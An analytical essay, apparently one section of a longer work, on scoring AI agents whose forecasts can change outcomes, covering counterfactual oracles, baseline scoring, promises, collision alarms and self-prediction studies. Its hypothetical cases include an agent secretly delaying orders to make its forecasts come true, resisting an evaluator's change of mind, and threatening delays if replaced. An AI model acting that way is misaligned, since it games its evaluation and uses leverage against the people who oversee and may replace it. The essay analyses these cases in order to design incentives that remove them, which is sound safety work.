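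The oracle can earn a reward only when its answer can't affect the world, so its best strategy is to state what it expects to happen if nobody reads the answer. This is why the design is called a "counterfactual oracle". It amounts to baseline scoring with silence as the default action.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the prediction, each company made a fixed profit between 0 and 25. If the prediction became public, the company made 70% of that profit plus 60% of the predicted figure. The network's error fell to zero for predictions that nobody read, but not for public ones.

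The trained oracle predicts a profit of 6 for a company that would make 6 if no prediction were published. Publishing the prediction raises the profit to 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8, which makes the prediction wrong. Only a prediction of 10.5 would still be correct after publication, but the oracle has no incentive to give it because it is not rewarded for accuracy after publication.

Counterfactual oracles can only answer questions with a clearly defined result that an automatic scorer can use, and that result has to occur even when nobody reads the answer. For example, asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if doctors test the treatment even when the answer goes unread. People also mustn't ask a second oracle the same question when the first oracle's answer goes unread, because the first might anticipate this and predict a world in which people act on the second oracle's answer.

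The method also wastes most of its data. If people leave one answer in a hundred unread, the oracle learns nothing from the other 99. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which answers go unread only in the model that the oracle uses for planning. People can then read every answer, but they have to trust the model's description of a world where the answers go unread.

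For questions that people have to act on, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a different design, which limits the oracle to a short list of answers that people consider safe. If the question is which research project to fund, for example, people can fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle for how much better its choice performs. This oracle can still make its own answer come true, and Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking it any question where naming an unlikely possibility would make it likely.

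An agent with an email account can still change the outcome through its emails when its report is hidden. To prevent this, a buyer's software could hold back both the report and the emails for, say, one order in twenty, and score the report after the delivery date. The agent couldn't have affected those deliveries unless it found some other channel. The buyer would lose the agent's help on those orders. The choice of orders would also have to stay secret, because an agent that knew which reports counted would have no reason to take care over the rest.

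### Choosing the default action

Doing nothing is often a poor default. Suppose the purchasing agent's job includes confirming each order, and unconfirmed orders have a 0.9 chance of being late. The agent confirms an order, which lowers the chance to 0.3, and honestly reports 0.3 to an evaluator who started at 0.5. If the default is to do nothing, the agent earns

(0.5 − 0.9)² − (0.3 − 0.9)² = −0.20.

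It would have earned 0.16 by reporting 0.9, which is false. In this case the default should include the agent's ordinary duties.

A developer can't define those duties as whatever the agent usually does, though. If agents have been delaying orders for months and the baseline is drawn from their recent behaviour, the delays would count as normal and the agents would be rewarded for predicting them. Farquhar and colleagues require a default that doesn't depend on the agent's current policy, because standard proofs that training converges rely on it. The requirement also rules out this abuse.

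They suggest three ways to estimate the baseline. The most principled is to choose a trustworthy default policy and simulate what would happen under it. If that is too difficult, developers can use a rule for how the delicate part of the world usually changes, or assume that it stays the same. Assuming no change would work badly for deliveries. If a port strike raised the chance of lateness from 0.3 to 0.8 and the baseline stayed at 0.3, an agent that honestly reported 0.8 would lose 0.21.

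Developers must also decide when the baseline starts. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* discusses this choice for agents that are penalized for changing the world relative to a baseline. In one of its test environments, the agent's task is to take a vase off a conveyor belt. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, the penalty can encourage the agent to put the vase back afterwards. This doesn't happen if the baseline is a world in which the agent stops acting from the current step onwards.

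Baseline scoring gives the agent no reason to undo anything, because the actual outcome isn't part of the score. But if the baseline restarted at each step, an agent could delay an order on Monday and earn credit for forecasting the delay on Tuesday. By then the chance of lateness would already be 0.95, so a forecast of 0.95 would score 0.2025 against a baseline set on Tuesday.

Farquhar and colleagues' method closes this loophole by giving each decision its own baseline. To score Monday's action, it calculates all later rewards as if the agent had taken the default action on Monday, so the delay earns no credit for making Tuesday's forecast easy. Tuesday's forecast can still reflect the delay, just as the barging agent could take the short way after an accident.

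### What experiments can't reveal

Randomly withholding an agent's help shows how often orders are late without that help. This is enough to estimate the baseline score if the agent finishes its report before doing anything that could affect the delivery, but not if it affects the delivery while gathering information.

Suppose an agent phones 100 suppliers to ask how their orders are going. Thirty say they are in trouble, so the agent reports that those orders will be late and the other 70 will be on time. The buyer, who had given each order a 0.5 chance of arriving on time, now fully believes the agent. But the calls also prompt all the suppliers to hurry, and every order arrives on time. In a comparison group of 100 similar orders without calls, 30 are late.

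These results have at least two explanations. The 30 suppliers who admitted to trouble may be exactly the ones who would have been late without a call. If so, the reports matched the baseline outcome perfectly, and the agent should earn 0.25 per order. Or the suppliers' answers may have had nothing to do with lateness. In that case, 9 of the 30 and 21 of the other 70 would have been late, the reports were wrong about 42 orders, and the agent should lose 0.17 per order.

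No experiment on real orders can decide between these explanations. To score a report, the evaluator needs to know both what the supplier said when the agent called and when the order would have arrived without a call, but it can't learn both from the same order. Farquhar and colleagues cite a 2005 theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl showing that this problem arises whenever an action affects something, here the phone call, that influences the result both along a path that counts and along one that doesn't.

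Some methods partly solve this problem. In a simulated market, developers can run the same order with and without the call. With real orders, the data still limit the score to between −0.35 and 0.25. The agent could also use sources it can check without the supplier noticing, such as a shipment-tracking page, or record a forecast before it calls.

Existing records are a poor substitute for a comparison group. In the example where announcing p makes the chance of lateness 0.3 + 0.5p, if the agent had always announced 0.6, the records would show that 60% of orders were late, twice the baseline. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that when the effect of a forecast is linear, the extra squared error from relying on such records grows with the square of the effect's strength and with the squared difference between the old forecasts and the new ones. They propose training another model that takes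 the announced forecast as an input, so that it can estimate what would have happened after a different announcement.

Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual control incentives*, describe another way an estimated baseline can go wrong. In their example, a game company's AI system matches new players with stronger opponents. A player who loses to someone with an expensive weapon may decide the weapon is worth buying. To discourage this manipulation, the company has the system predict purchases as if the match had not changed the player's opinion of the weapons.

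The repair works if the choice is between a plain sword and a flashy one, because players learn the same skills from seeing either. It can fail if the expensive weapon is a mace. A player who loses to a mace learns something about using one and also comes to value it more, so the two changes always occur together in the data. The system may attribute the purchase to the new skill. It then predicts that the player would buy the mace even if their opinion of it hadn't changed, and keeps arranging the same matches.

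A similar mistake could affect baseline scoring. Suppose a developer estimates the baseline chance of lateness partly from the number of complaints about a supplier. If the agent's own emails provoke complaints, the estimate will rise, as if the supplier had been likely to be late anyway. Farquhar and colleagues' rule would prevent this by requiring that the baseline estimate not depend on anything the agent's action affects. In practice, this means using only information from before the agent acted.

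### Side effects without an incentive

An agent that earns nothing by changing the outcome also has no accuracy incentive to avoid changing it. For example, it might ask a small supplier for so many updates that the staff fall behind, and it would still get a full accuracy score if its forecast matched the baseline.

Farquhar and colleagues saw this kind of effect when they applied their method to Krueger and colleagues' news recommendation simulation. They treated users' tastes, but not their loyalty, as delicate, since a recommender may fairly win regular visitors by serving them well. All three ways of estimating the baseline slowed the change in users' tastes without much loss of accuracy. The version with a default policy, which recommended articles at random, did slightly better than the others.

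But users' tastes still changed. Even a random recommender changes them somewhat, and an accurate one changes them faster because it keeps showing people the same topics. Krueger and colleagues' context swapping reduced the change at first but had increased it by the end.

Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing an incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate part of the world is also stable, meaning that actions with some other purpose are unlikely to harm it. They compare something stable to a puzzle box, which opens easily if you press the right spots but stays shut if you use it as a mallet. They know of no general way to prove stability. Political beliefs may be fairly stable, but perhaps not if the articles a person finds most interesting also happen to radicalize them.

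Removing the incentive can still prevent much harm. In a comment on Armstrong and Gorman's post, a reader imagines a website that suggests five articles in a row. A visitor clicks on each suggested cat article with a probability of 0.5 and leaves otherwise. The first panda article has only a 0.4 chance of a click, but anyone who reads it becomes so fond of pandas that they click on all the rest. Five panda articles therefore average two clicks, compared with about 0.97 for five cat articles. A system that ignores its effect on visitors' tastes bases its choice on the 0.4 chance and suggests cat articles. The reader also points out that if every available article changes people's opinions, their opinions will change whatever the system's incentives are.

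In a 2025 revision of their paper, Carey and colleagues added a category, impact incentives, to cover side effects. A buyer who wants to prevent side effects needs something besides the accuracy score, such as a separate reward for on-time delivery or a limit on how often the agent may contact a supplier.

### Accurate beliefs about a world that did not happen

Baseline scoring ignores the actual outcome, which still affects the evaluator. A saboteur could report the baseline chance of 0.3, earn the full 0.04, and then delay the order until the chance of lateness was 0.95. The evaluator's expected Brier loss on the real delivery would then be 0.47, almost twice what it was at the start. Baseline scoring removes the reward for this delay, but if the agent has some other reason to cause it, the score won't reveal it.

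Baseline scoring can penalize an agent for telling the truth. Suppose the warehouse in the earlier example really is full, and the agent says so. The evaluator cancels all ten orders and is now correctly certain that none will arrive. The agent gains 0.25 for correcting the belief about the warehouse. But if the agent had stayed silent, each order would have had an even chance of arriving, so baseline scoring treats the evaluator's certainty about the orders as a mistake. The agent loses 0.25 on each of the ten orders, for a total score of −2.25.

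The evaluator can avoid this by estimating both how likely each order is to arrive and how likely it would have been to arrive if the agent had taken its default action. Only the second estimate should count towards the baseline score. After the truthful warning, the evaluator would still give each order an even chance of arriving without the agent's intervention, so the agent would keep its 0.25. If the agent had lied about a warehouse that had room, it would have lost 0.75.

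Asking both questions also helps the expediter. It can tell the evaluator that the order has a 0.3 chance of being late if left alone and a 0.05 chance if the expediter presses the supplier. The evaluator learns the baseline chance, which earns the agent 0.04, and knows not to pay for backup stock.

But the agent has no accuracy incentive to get the 0.05 right, because the baseline score doesn't cover that figure. If the evaluator scored it by its Brier loss on the real delivery, the agent would again have a reason to steer the delivery. Removing the uncertainty term from the loss, as Boeken and colleagues propose, would reduce this incentive, but the evaluator would need several similar orders to estimate that term. For a single order, the evaluator can ask what the agent intends to do and later check whether the agent did it.

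## Promises, plans and warnings

Baseline scoring also marks down agents for ordinary reliable work. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is an even chance that a report will be ready at five. The agent says "the report will be ready at five", the evaluator fully believes it, and the agent finishes on time. If the default is to say and do nothing, there would have been no report, so the baseline chance is 0 and the agent earns

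(0.5 − 0)² − (1 − 0)² = −0.75.

A developer could include the report in the agent's ordinary duties, but that only helps with work someone has already assigned. If the agent also offers to translate the report and then does so, it again makes its own statement true and loses points. A general ban on making beliefs true would stop agents from offering to do something and then doing it.

The original accuracy test gives the agent 0.25 for the finished report, and it would give the same score to an agent that said the report would not be ready and then stopped working. The test scores both statements as forecasts, although each agent was telling the evaluator what it had decided to do.

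### Predicting and intending

A student who says "I am going to fail this exam" may be making a prediction or announcing a plan to leave the paper blank. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* uses this sentence to show that grammar can't separate the two. In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) separates them by the justification the speaker would give. A student making a prediction would point to evidence, such as poor marks on practice papers, while one announcing a plan would give reasons for failing, perhaps as a protest against the school.

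Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, compares predicting that you will lose a match with deciding to throw it. Either way, you expect to lose. But when you predict a loss, you are answering whether you will lose, a question anyone could ask about any player. When you decide to throw the match, you are answering whether to lose, which only you can settle.

This explains more clearly what the saboteur in the supplier example does wrong, which is to present a decision as a prediction. If asked why the order will be late, an honest forecaster might say that the supplier has missed four of its last ten deadlines. The saboteur's real answer is that a delay would improve its score, which is a reason to cause the delay, not evidence about the supplier.

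Predictions and stated intentions also go wrong in different ways. When people don't do what they said they would, the mistake is usually in what they did rather than in what they said, as with Anscombe's shopper who picked up margarine instead of butter. An agent that abandons the report at four o'clock and lowers its forecast of finishing it to 0.05 will get an excellent accuracy score even though it didn't finish the report.

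Many philosophers think that intending to do something involves believing that you will do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes Paul Grice's objection that if a decision could justify this belief without prior evidence, the belief would be "licensed wishful thinking". Grice thought that we instead infer what we will do from what we have decided and what we know about our abilities.

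In his early work, David Velleman let the belief come first. He treated an intention as an expectation that fulfils itself, because people want to understand what they are doing and so tend to do what they expect. In *Free Will XV*, lecture notes on Velleman, Holton points out that someone whose expectations fulfil themselves in this way can correctly affirm either of two incompatible statements. If an agent has time to finish the report or the budget by five, but not both, it will be right whichever one it says it will finish.

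Michael Bratman objected that if we had a general tendency to fulfil our expectations, someone who expected to trip over a step would be motivated to trip. People don't seem to have this motive, but an agent rewarded for accurate forecasts does. Another objection is that Velleman's account makes intention look like a leap of faith, as when someone believes they can jump a chasm only because believing it will get them across. Kieran Setiya suggests that intentions may be exempt from the usual demand for evidence when we know how to do what we intend. An agent that followed this principle would not announce that it will finish a kind of task it has never learned to do.

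Someone can also intend to do something without being confident that they will do it. You might intend to post some bills on the way to work even though you know you often forget. An agent in this position can say, "I intend to finish by five, and I have met 80 of my last 100 deadlines."

Hieronymi contrasts two characters who expect to fail. Professor Procrastinate has good reason to write a review but predicts that he won't. He can look for a way to make himself write it, or decline the invitation. Pierre, a character invented by the philosopher Stephen White, expects to give away a friend's secret sooner or later, so he gives it away now to impress some popular people. White objects that Pierre is treating his own unreliability as an opportunity. An agent that expects to miss a deadline may reasonably ask for help or turn the job down. It would be reasoning like Pierre if it took the forecast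 as permission to stop trying.

### What a promise adds

When people promise, they give someone else a claim on what they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) quotes a principle by T. M. Scanlon. In outline, it applies when A deliberately leads B to expect that A will do something, A knows that B wants to be sure of it and means to provide that assurance, and both understand this. A must then do it unless B consents to A not doing it or there is some special justification.

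The last condition matters for scoring. Suppose the agent has said there is a 0.95 chance that the report will be ready, and the evaluator then asks it to drop the report for an urgent order. A person who had promised the report would be free of that promise. But the agent's Brier loss will be 0.9025 if it does as the evaluator asks, and only 0.0025 if it ignores the request and finishes the report. Rewarding accuracy therefore encourages the agent to resist the evaluator's change of mind. To avoid this, the evaluator could record promises as kept or broken, and delete a promise from the record after releasing the agent from it.

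Scanlon's critics say his account is circular. B has reason to trust A because A is obligated, but A is obligated only once B trusts A. This is much like a forecast with two fixed points. If B trusts A, A is obligated and will probably perform, and if B doesn't, A isn't obligated and may not perform.

Roth (2016), in *Intention, Expectation, and Promissory Obligation*, proposes that B breaks the circle by accepting the promise. On his view, accepting involves intending that A do the thing, and intentions don't normally need prior evidence. Critics may feel that this moves Grice's worry from A to B. But it does explain why someone who overhears the promise, and correctly believes that A will keep it, can't release A from it.

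### A collision alarm

Warnings have the opposite problem, because people's responses to a good warning often make it false. For example, a driver thinks the chance of a crash is 0.5, but without a warning it is 0.6. A collision alarm announces 0.6, and the driver believes it and brakes, which cuts the chance to 0.05.

Scored against what happens, the driver's original belief has a loss of 0.25. The new belief has an expected loss of

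(0.6 − 0.05)² + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.35.

The alarm therefore fails the original accuracy test, even though it has probably prevented a crash. Scored against the baseline, the new belief has a loss of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, slightly better than 0.25, so the alarm passes.

The original test would also encourage a worse alarm. Suppose the driver brakes only if they think the chance of a crash is above 0.55.

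| Alarm announces | Chance of a crash | Expected loss against what happens | Expected loss against the baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.2425 | 0.2425 |
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

An alarm trained to be accurate about what happens would do best by announcing a 0.55 chance of a crash, the highest number that doesn't make the driver brake. It would pass the test and leave the driver with a 0.6 chance of crashing. Baseline scoring favours announcing 0.6, the honest estimate of the risk if the driver doesn't brake.

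As in the warehouse example, the belief to score is the one about what would have happened otherwise. After braking sensibly, a driver puts the chance of a crash at 0.05. Scoring that belief against the baseline would give the alarm −0.29, even though its warning worked.

Drivers also need to understand that 0.6 assumes no warning. About five crashes will follow a hundred such alarms. A driver who takes 0.6 as a forecast of what will happen may conclude that the alarm exaggerates twelvefold and stop braking when it sounds, which raises the chance of a crash back to 0.6.

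### Disclosure and authorisation

The promise and the alarm are both good ways of affecting an outcome one has spoken about. The saboteur's delay isn't. Two conditions might separate them:

- **Disclosure:** the evaluator knows that the agent affects the outcome, and how.
- **Authorisation:** the evaluator would accept the change in the world on its own merits, leaving aside whether it makes anyone's belief accurate.

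| Case | Disclosure | Authorisation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A promise to finish a report | Met | Met, if the evaluator wants the report |
| A collision alarm | Met, if the driver knows that 0.6 assumes no warning | Met |
| A secretly delayed supplier | Not met | Not met |
| A doctor's encouraging prognosis | Often not met | Met |
| A disclosed threat | Met | Not met |

The doctor's case shows why authorisation isn't enough. Suppose a patient's chance of walking again is 0.4 + 0.5p, where p is the patient's own confidence, because hopeful patients do more of their exercises. The patient's confidence starts at 0.5, so the chance is 0.65. If the doctor says the chance is 0.8 and the patient believes it, the chance rises to 0.8 and the prognosis is correct. If the doctor says recovery is certain and the patient believes it, the chance rises only to 0.9.

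The patient wants to walk, so authorisation favours the exaggeration. The original accuracy test favours it too, because the expected loss is 0.16 for a belief of 0.8 and 0.1 for certainty. But a patient who is certain of recovery may not fit a ramp at home, and one in ten such patients will need it.

If the doctor explains how confidence affects recovery, the exaggeration no longer works. The patient can work out that even complete confidence gives only a 0.9 chance of recovery, so there is no good reason to be certain. The only reasonable belief is then 0.8, the fixed point. In general, an evaluator who fully understands how a belief affects an outcome can reasonably hold only a belief that matches the chance it produces.

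Openness might weaken the effect. A patient who learns that the doctor is trying to be encouraging may become less hopeful. But the doctor here can still say something true and useful: "You have about a 65% chance as things stand, and about 80% if you keep up the exercises."

Authorisation alone is also not enough when an agent helps in secret. If the expediter from the supplier example forecasts a 0.05 chance of lateness and quietly presses the supplier, the buyer gets the goods on time and would have approved of the pressure. But the buyer may conclude that the supplier is reliable and place the next order without the agent, and that order will have a 0.3 chance of being late.

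Disclosure isn't enough, because an agent can disclose a threat. Suppose it says, "If you replace me, I will hold up this order until the chance of a delay is 0.95." The evaluator then knows what the agent will do and how. If the evaluator gives in and keeps the agent, the agent leaves the order alone, and nothing in its record looks wrong.

Scoring the agent on accuracy makes the threat more credible. People who make threats often have little to gain from carrying them out once the other side has refused. But if the evaluator replaces this agent and still counts its forecast towards its score, the agent expects a loss of 0.0475 if it delays the order and 0.6325 if it doesn't. Roth mentions "threat-promises" in passing and says they create no real obligation, but scoring a threat as a forecast gives the agent a reason to carry it out.

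The same words could be an honest warning. An agent might say that replacing it halfway through an order will probably cause a delay because its successor won't know whom to call. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a standing objection that theories based on expectations, like Scanlon's, can't distinguish promising from advising, warning and threatening, because all four create expectations. It helps to compare the prediction with a baseline in which the old agent does nothing to delay the order. The statement is a warning if the order would still be late after a replacement, and a threat if the delay depends on the agent choosing to cause it.

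When there are several fixed points, the disclosure condition can allow forecasts that the authorisation condition rules out. In the earlier bank-run example, depositors who understood everything could still reasonably put the chance of a run at 0.1 or 0.9, since either forecast would be correct. Disclosure allows both forecasts, but depositors would authorise only 0.1, because they would rather keep their bank.

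The weak point of authorisation is the phrase "would accept". Roth describes an old friend who lives far away and promises to visit in May. You would have preferred a visit later in the summer, and you want one in May only because of the promise. Roth asks whether that preference is enough to bind your friend, and answers that you can settle the matter by accepting or refusing the promise. Stephen Darwall adds that you must accept freely, and not because the other person has forced, manipulated or deceived you. So an evaluator who renews an agent's contract under threat has not authorised what they agreed to.

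Asking for acceptance every time would be tiresome. Roth worries about people who receive too many promises to keep track of, as an evaluator supervising a hundred agents would. He allows that someone who asks for a promise has implicitly accepted it, so a buyer who requests a report by five needn't also accept the agent's promise to deliver it. When the evaluator hasn't requested a change, their silence is a poor substitute for consent. An evaluator can also only authorise things on their own behalf, so a buyer who is delighted for an agent to get their order moved ahead of another customer's can't consent for that customer.

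An agent that meets both conditions may change the outcome, but that doesn't mean it has told anyone about the world as it found it. The evaluator should still ask separately for a baseline forecast and a statement of intention, then give the forecast a baseline score and record the intention as kept, broken or released. An agent might pass off a plan as a forecast to avoid asking permission. So when the agent can settle an outcome itself, the evaluator should ask what it has decided to do and why, rather than how likely the outcome is.

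### Whether agents can forecast their own conduct

Disclosure requires agents to say how they will behave, and current models aren't good at this. In *Strangers to Themselves*, the 2026 study of self-prediction described earlier, Phil Blandfort and Urja Pawar gave each model much more help by showing it the exact test questions, then asked how often it would behave in a certain way. The correlation between its answers and its measured behaviour was 0.24. When they asked the same model about "capable AI agents in general", the correlation was 0.28, a difference that chance could explain. The average of what other models said about themselves predicted the model's behaviour better, with a correlation of 0.35.

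The models' estimates also favored themselves. On tests where a high rate is harmful, they gave rates 0.15 lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. One test measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when someone disputes it. Llama 3.3 70B estimated that it would do so 0% of the time in every subject.

An evaluator who wants to know how reliable an agent is should therefore look at its record. Given the same past results, a separate model predicted a model's behaviour better than the model itself did (0.28 against 0.19). But the models were predicting general tendencies, not announcing a plan and then trying to carry it out. An agent that has said "ready at five" can refer back to that statement while it works, so it may keep its promises better than it predicts its habits, though the study doesn't test this.

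Training helps in a limited way. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour, including how readily they agreed with statements. For the Llama model, the correlation between its predictions of this tendency and its behaviour rose from 0.46 to 0.93. But training also changed the tendency itself, by 0.27 on their scale, compared with 0.05 for a Gemma model. They conclude that the trained Llama's predictions partly describe the model as it was before training.

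They call this a fixed-point problem. The developer trains the model on an accurate record of its behaviour, and the training makes the record out of date. The developer could measure the behaviour again and retrain the model, but as with repeated forecasts of bank runs, the process settles only if the changes get smaller each round. They ran one round, so it isn't known whether the process would settle.

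They also found that models can learn to predict a single response without learning their general habits. After training on 30,000 such questions, Llama's accuracy at predicting features of its next response rose from 45.8% to 73.6%. The average correlation for its descriptions of its own tendencies rose only from 0.18 to 0.19.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) gives more reason for optimism. It trained two models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour. Both improved substantially, even on a kind of test that wasn't in the training data, in which a question contains a planted hint such as a suggested answer. This skill is closer to what disclosure needs, because an evaluator wants to know whether an agent would still have delayed an order if its score hadn't depended on the delivery date.

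### Training on descriptions that become true

Developers could also try to change a model by training it on documents that describe it. Anthropic's persona selection model, a theory of how AI assistants work, suggests why this might succeed. A language model first learns to continue all sorts of text. On this theory, an assistant is a character that the model simulates, and the character's traits largely determine how the assistant behaves. If those documents describe the assistant as honest, the model may simulate an honest character.

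There is some evidence for the general effect. Researchers have found that models trained from the start on text about misaligned AI systems become less aligned, and that text about well-behaved AI systems has the opposite effect. One grant-maker has put $5,000 towards generating about 5,000 novels in which AI turns out well, hoping to get them into training data.

A more ambitious proposal is to train a model on documents saying that its developer used a new technique and that the technique gave the model good traits. If the model believes the documents, it may behave as they describe, and then the technique has worked. Supporters see this as honest because the documents end up being true.

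Whether training a model on documents about itself makes them true depends on how much the training changes its behavior. Suppose a model admits 60% of its mistakes, and the documents put the figure at 95%. If training closes half the gap, the model will admit 77.5% of its mistakes, and the documents will still be wrong. Another round might raise that to about 86%, so repeated training could eventually make the documents nearly true. Until then, the developer has given the model a false belief about itself.

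The documents may also contain claims that training can't make true. If a document says that testers measured the 95% rate last spring, and nobody did, that claim stays false even if the model later behaves well. A model capable enough to notice the fabrication may trust its developer less.

The developer could avoid most of this by writing the documents as statements of intention: "We want this model to admit its mistakes, and we are training it on this text because such training tends to produce the behaviour it describes." This meets the disclosure condition. A model can believe every word before the training has worked, and if the training fails, the developer has failed to do what it intended but hasn't told the model anything false. It is unclear whether such documents would change behaviour as much as invented test results would, but developers could find out by trying both.

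Authorisation is harder to apply. The training may shape the values the model would use to judge the change, much as the friend's promise created your wish for a visit in May. So the model's later approval is weak evidence that the change was acceptable. Developers and users can still ask whether they would want a model that admits its mistakes if no document had ever described such a model.

A developer who trains a model on documents about its honesty needs to check that the model has become honest. The model will probably say that it is honest, whether or not its behaviour has changed. The developer therefore has to measure how often it admits mistakes, preferably on tasks that the documents never mention, and compare the result with the result for the same model before training.
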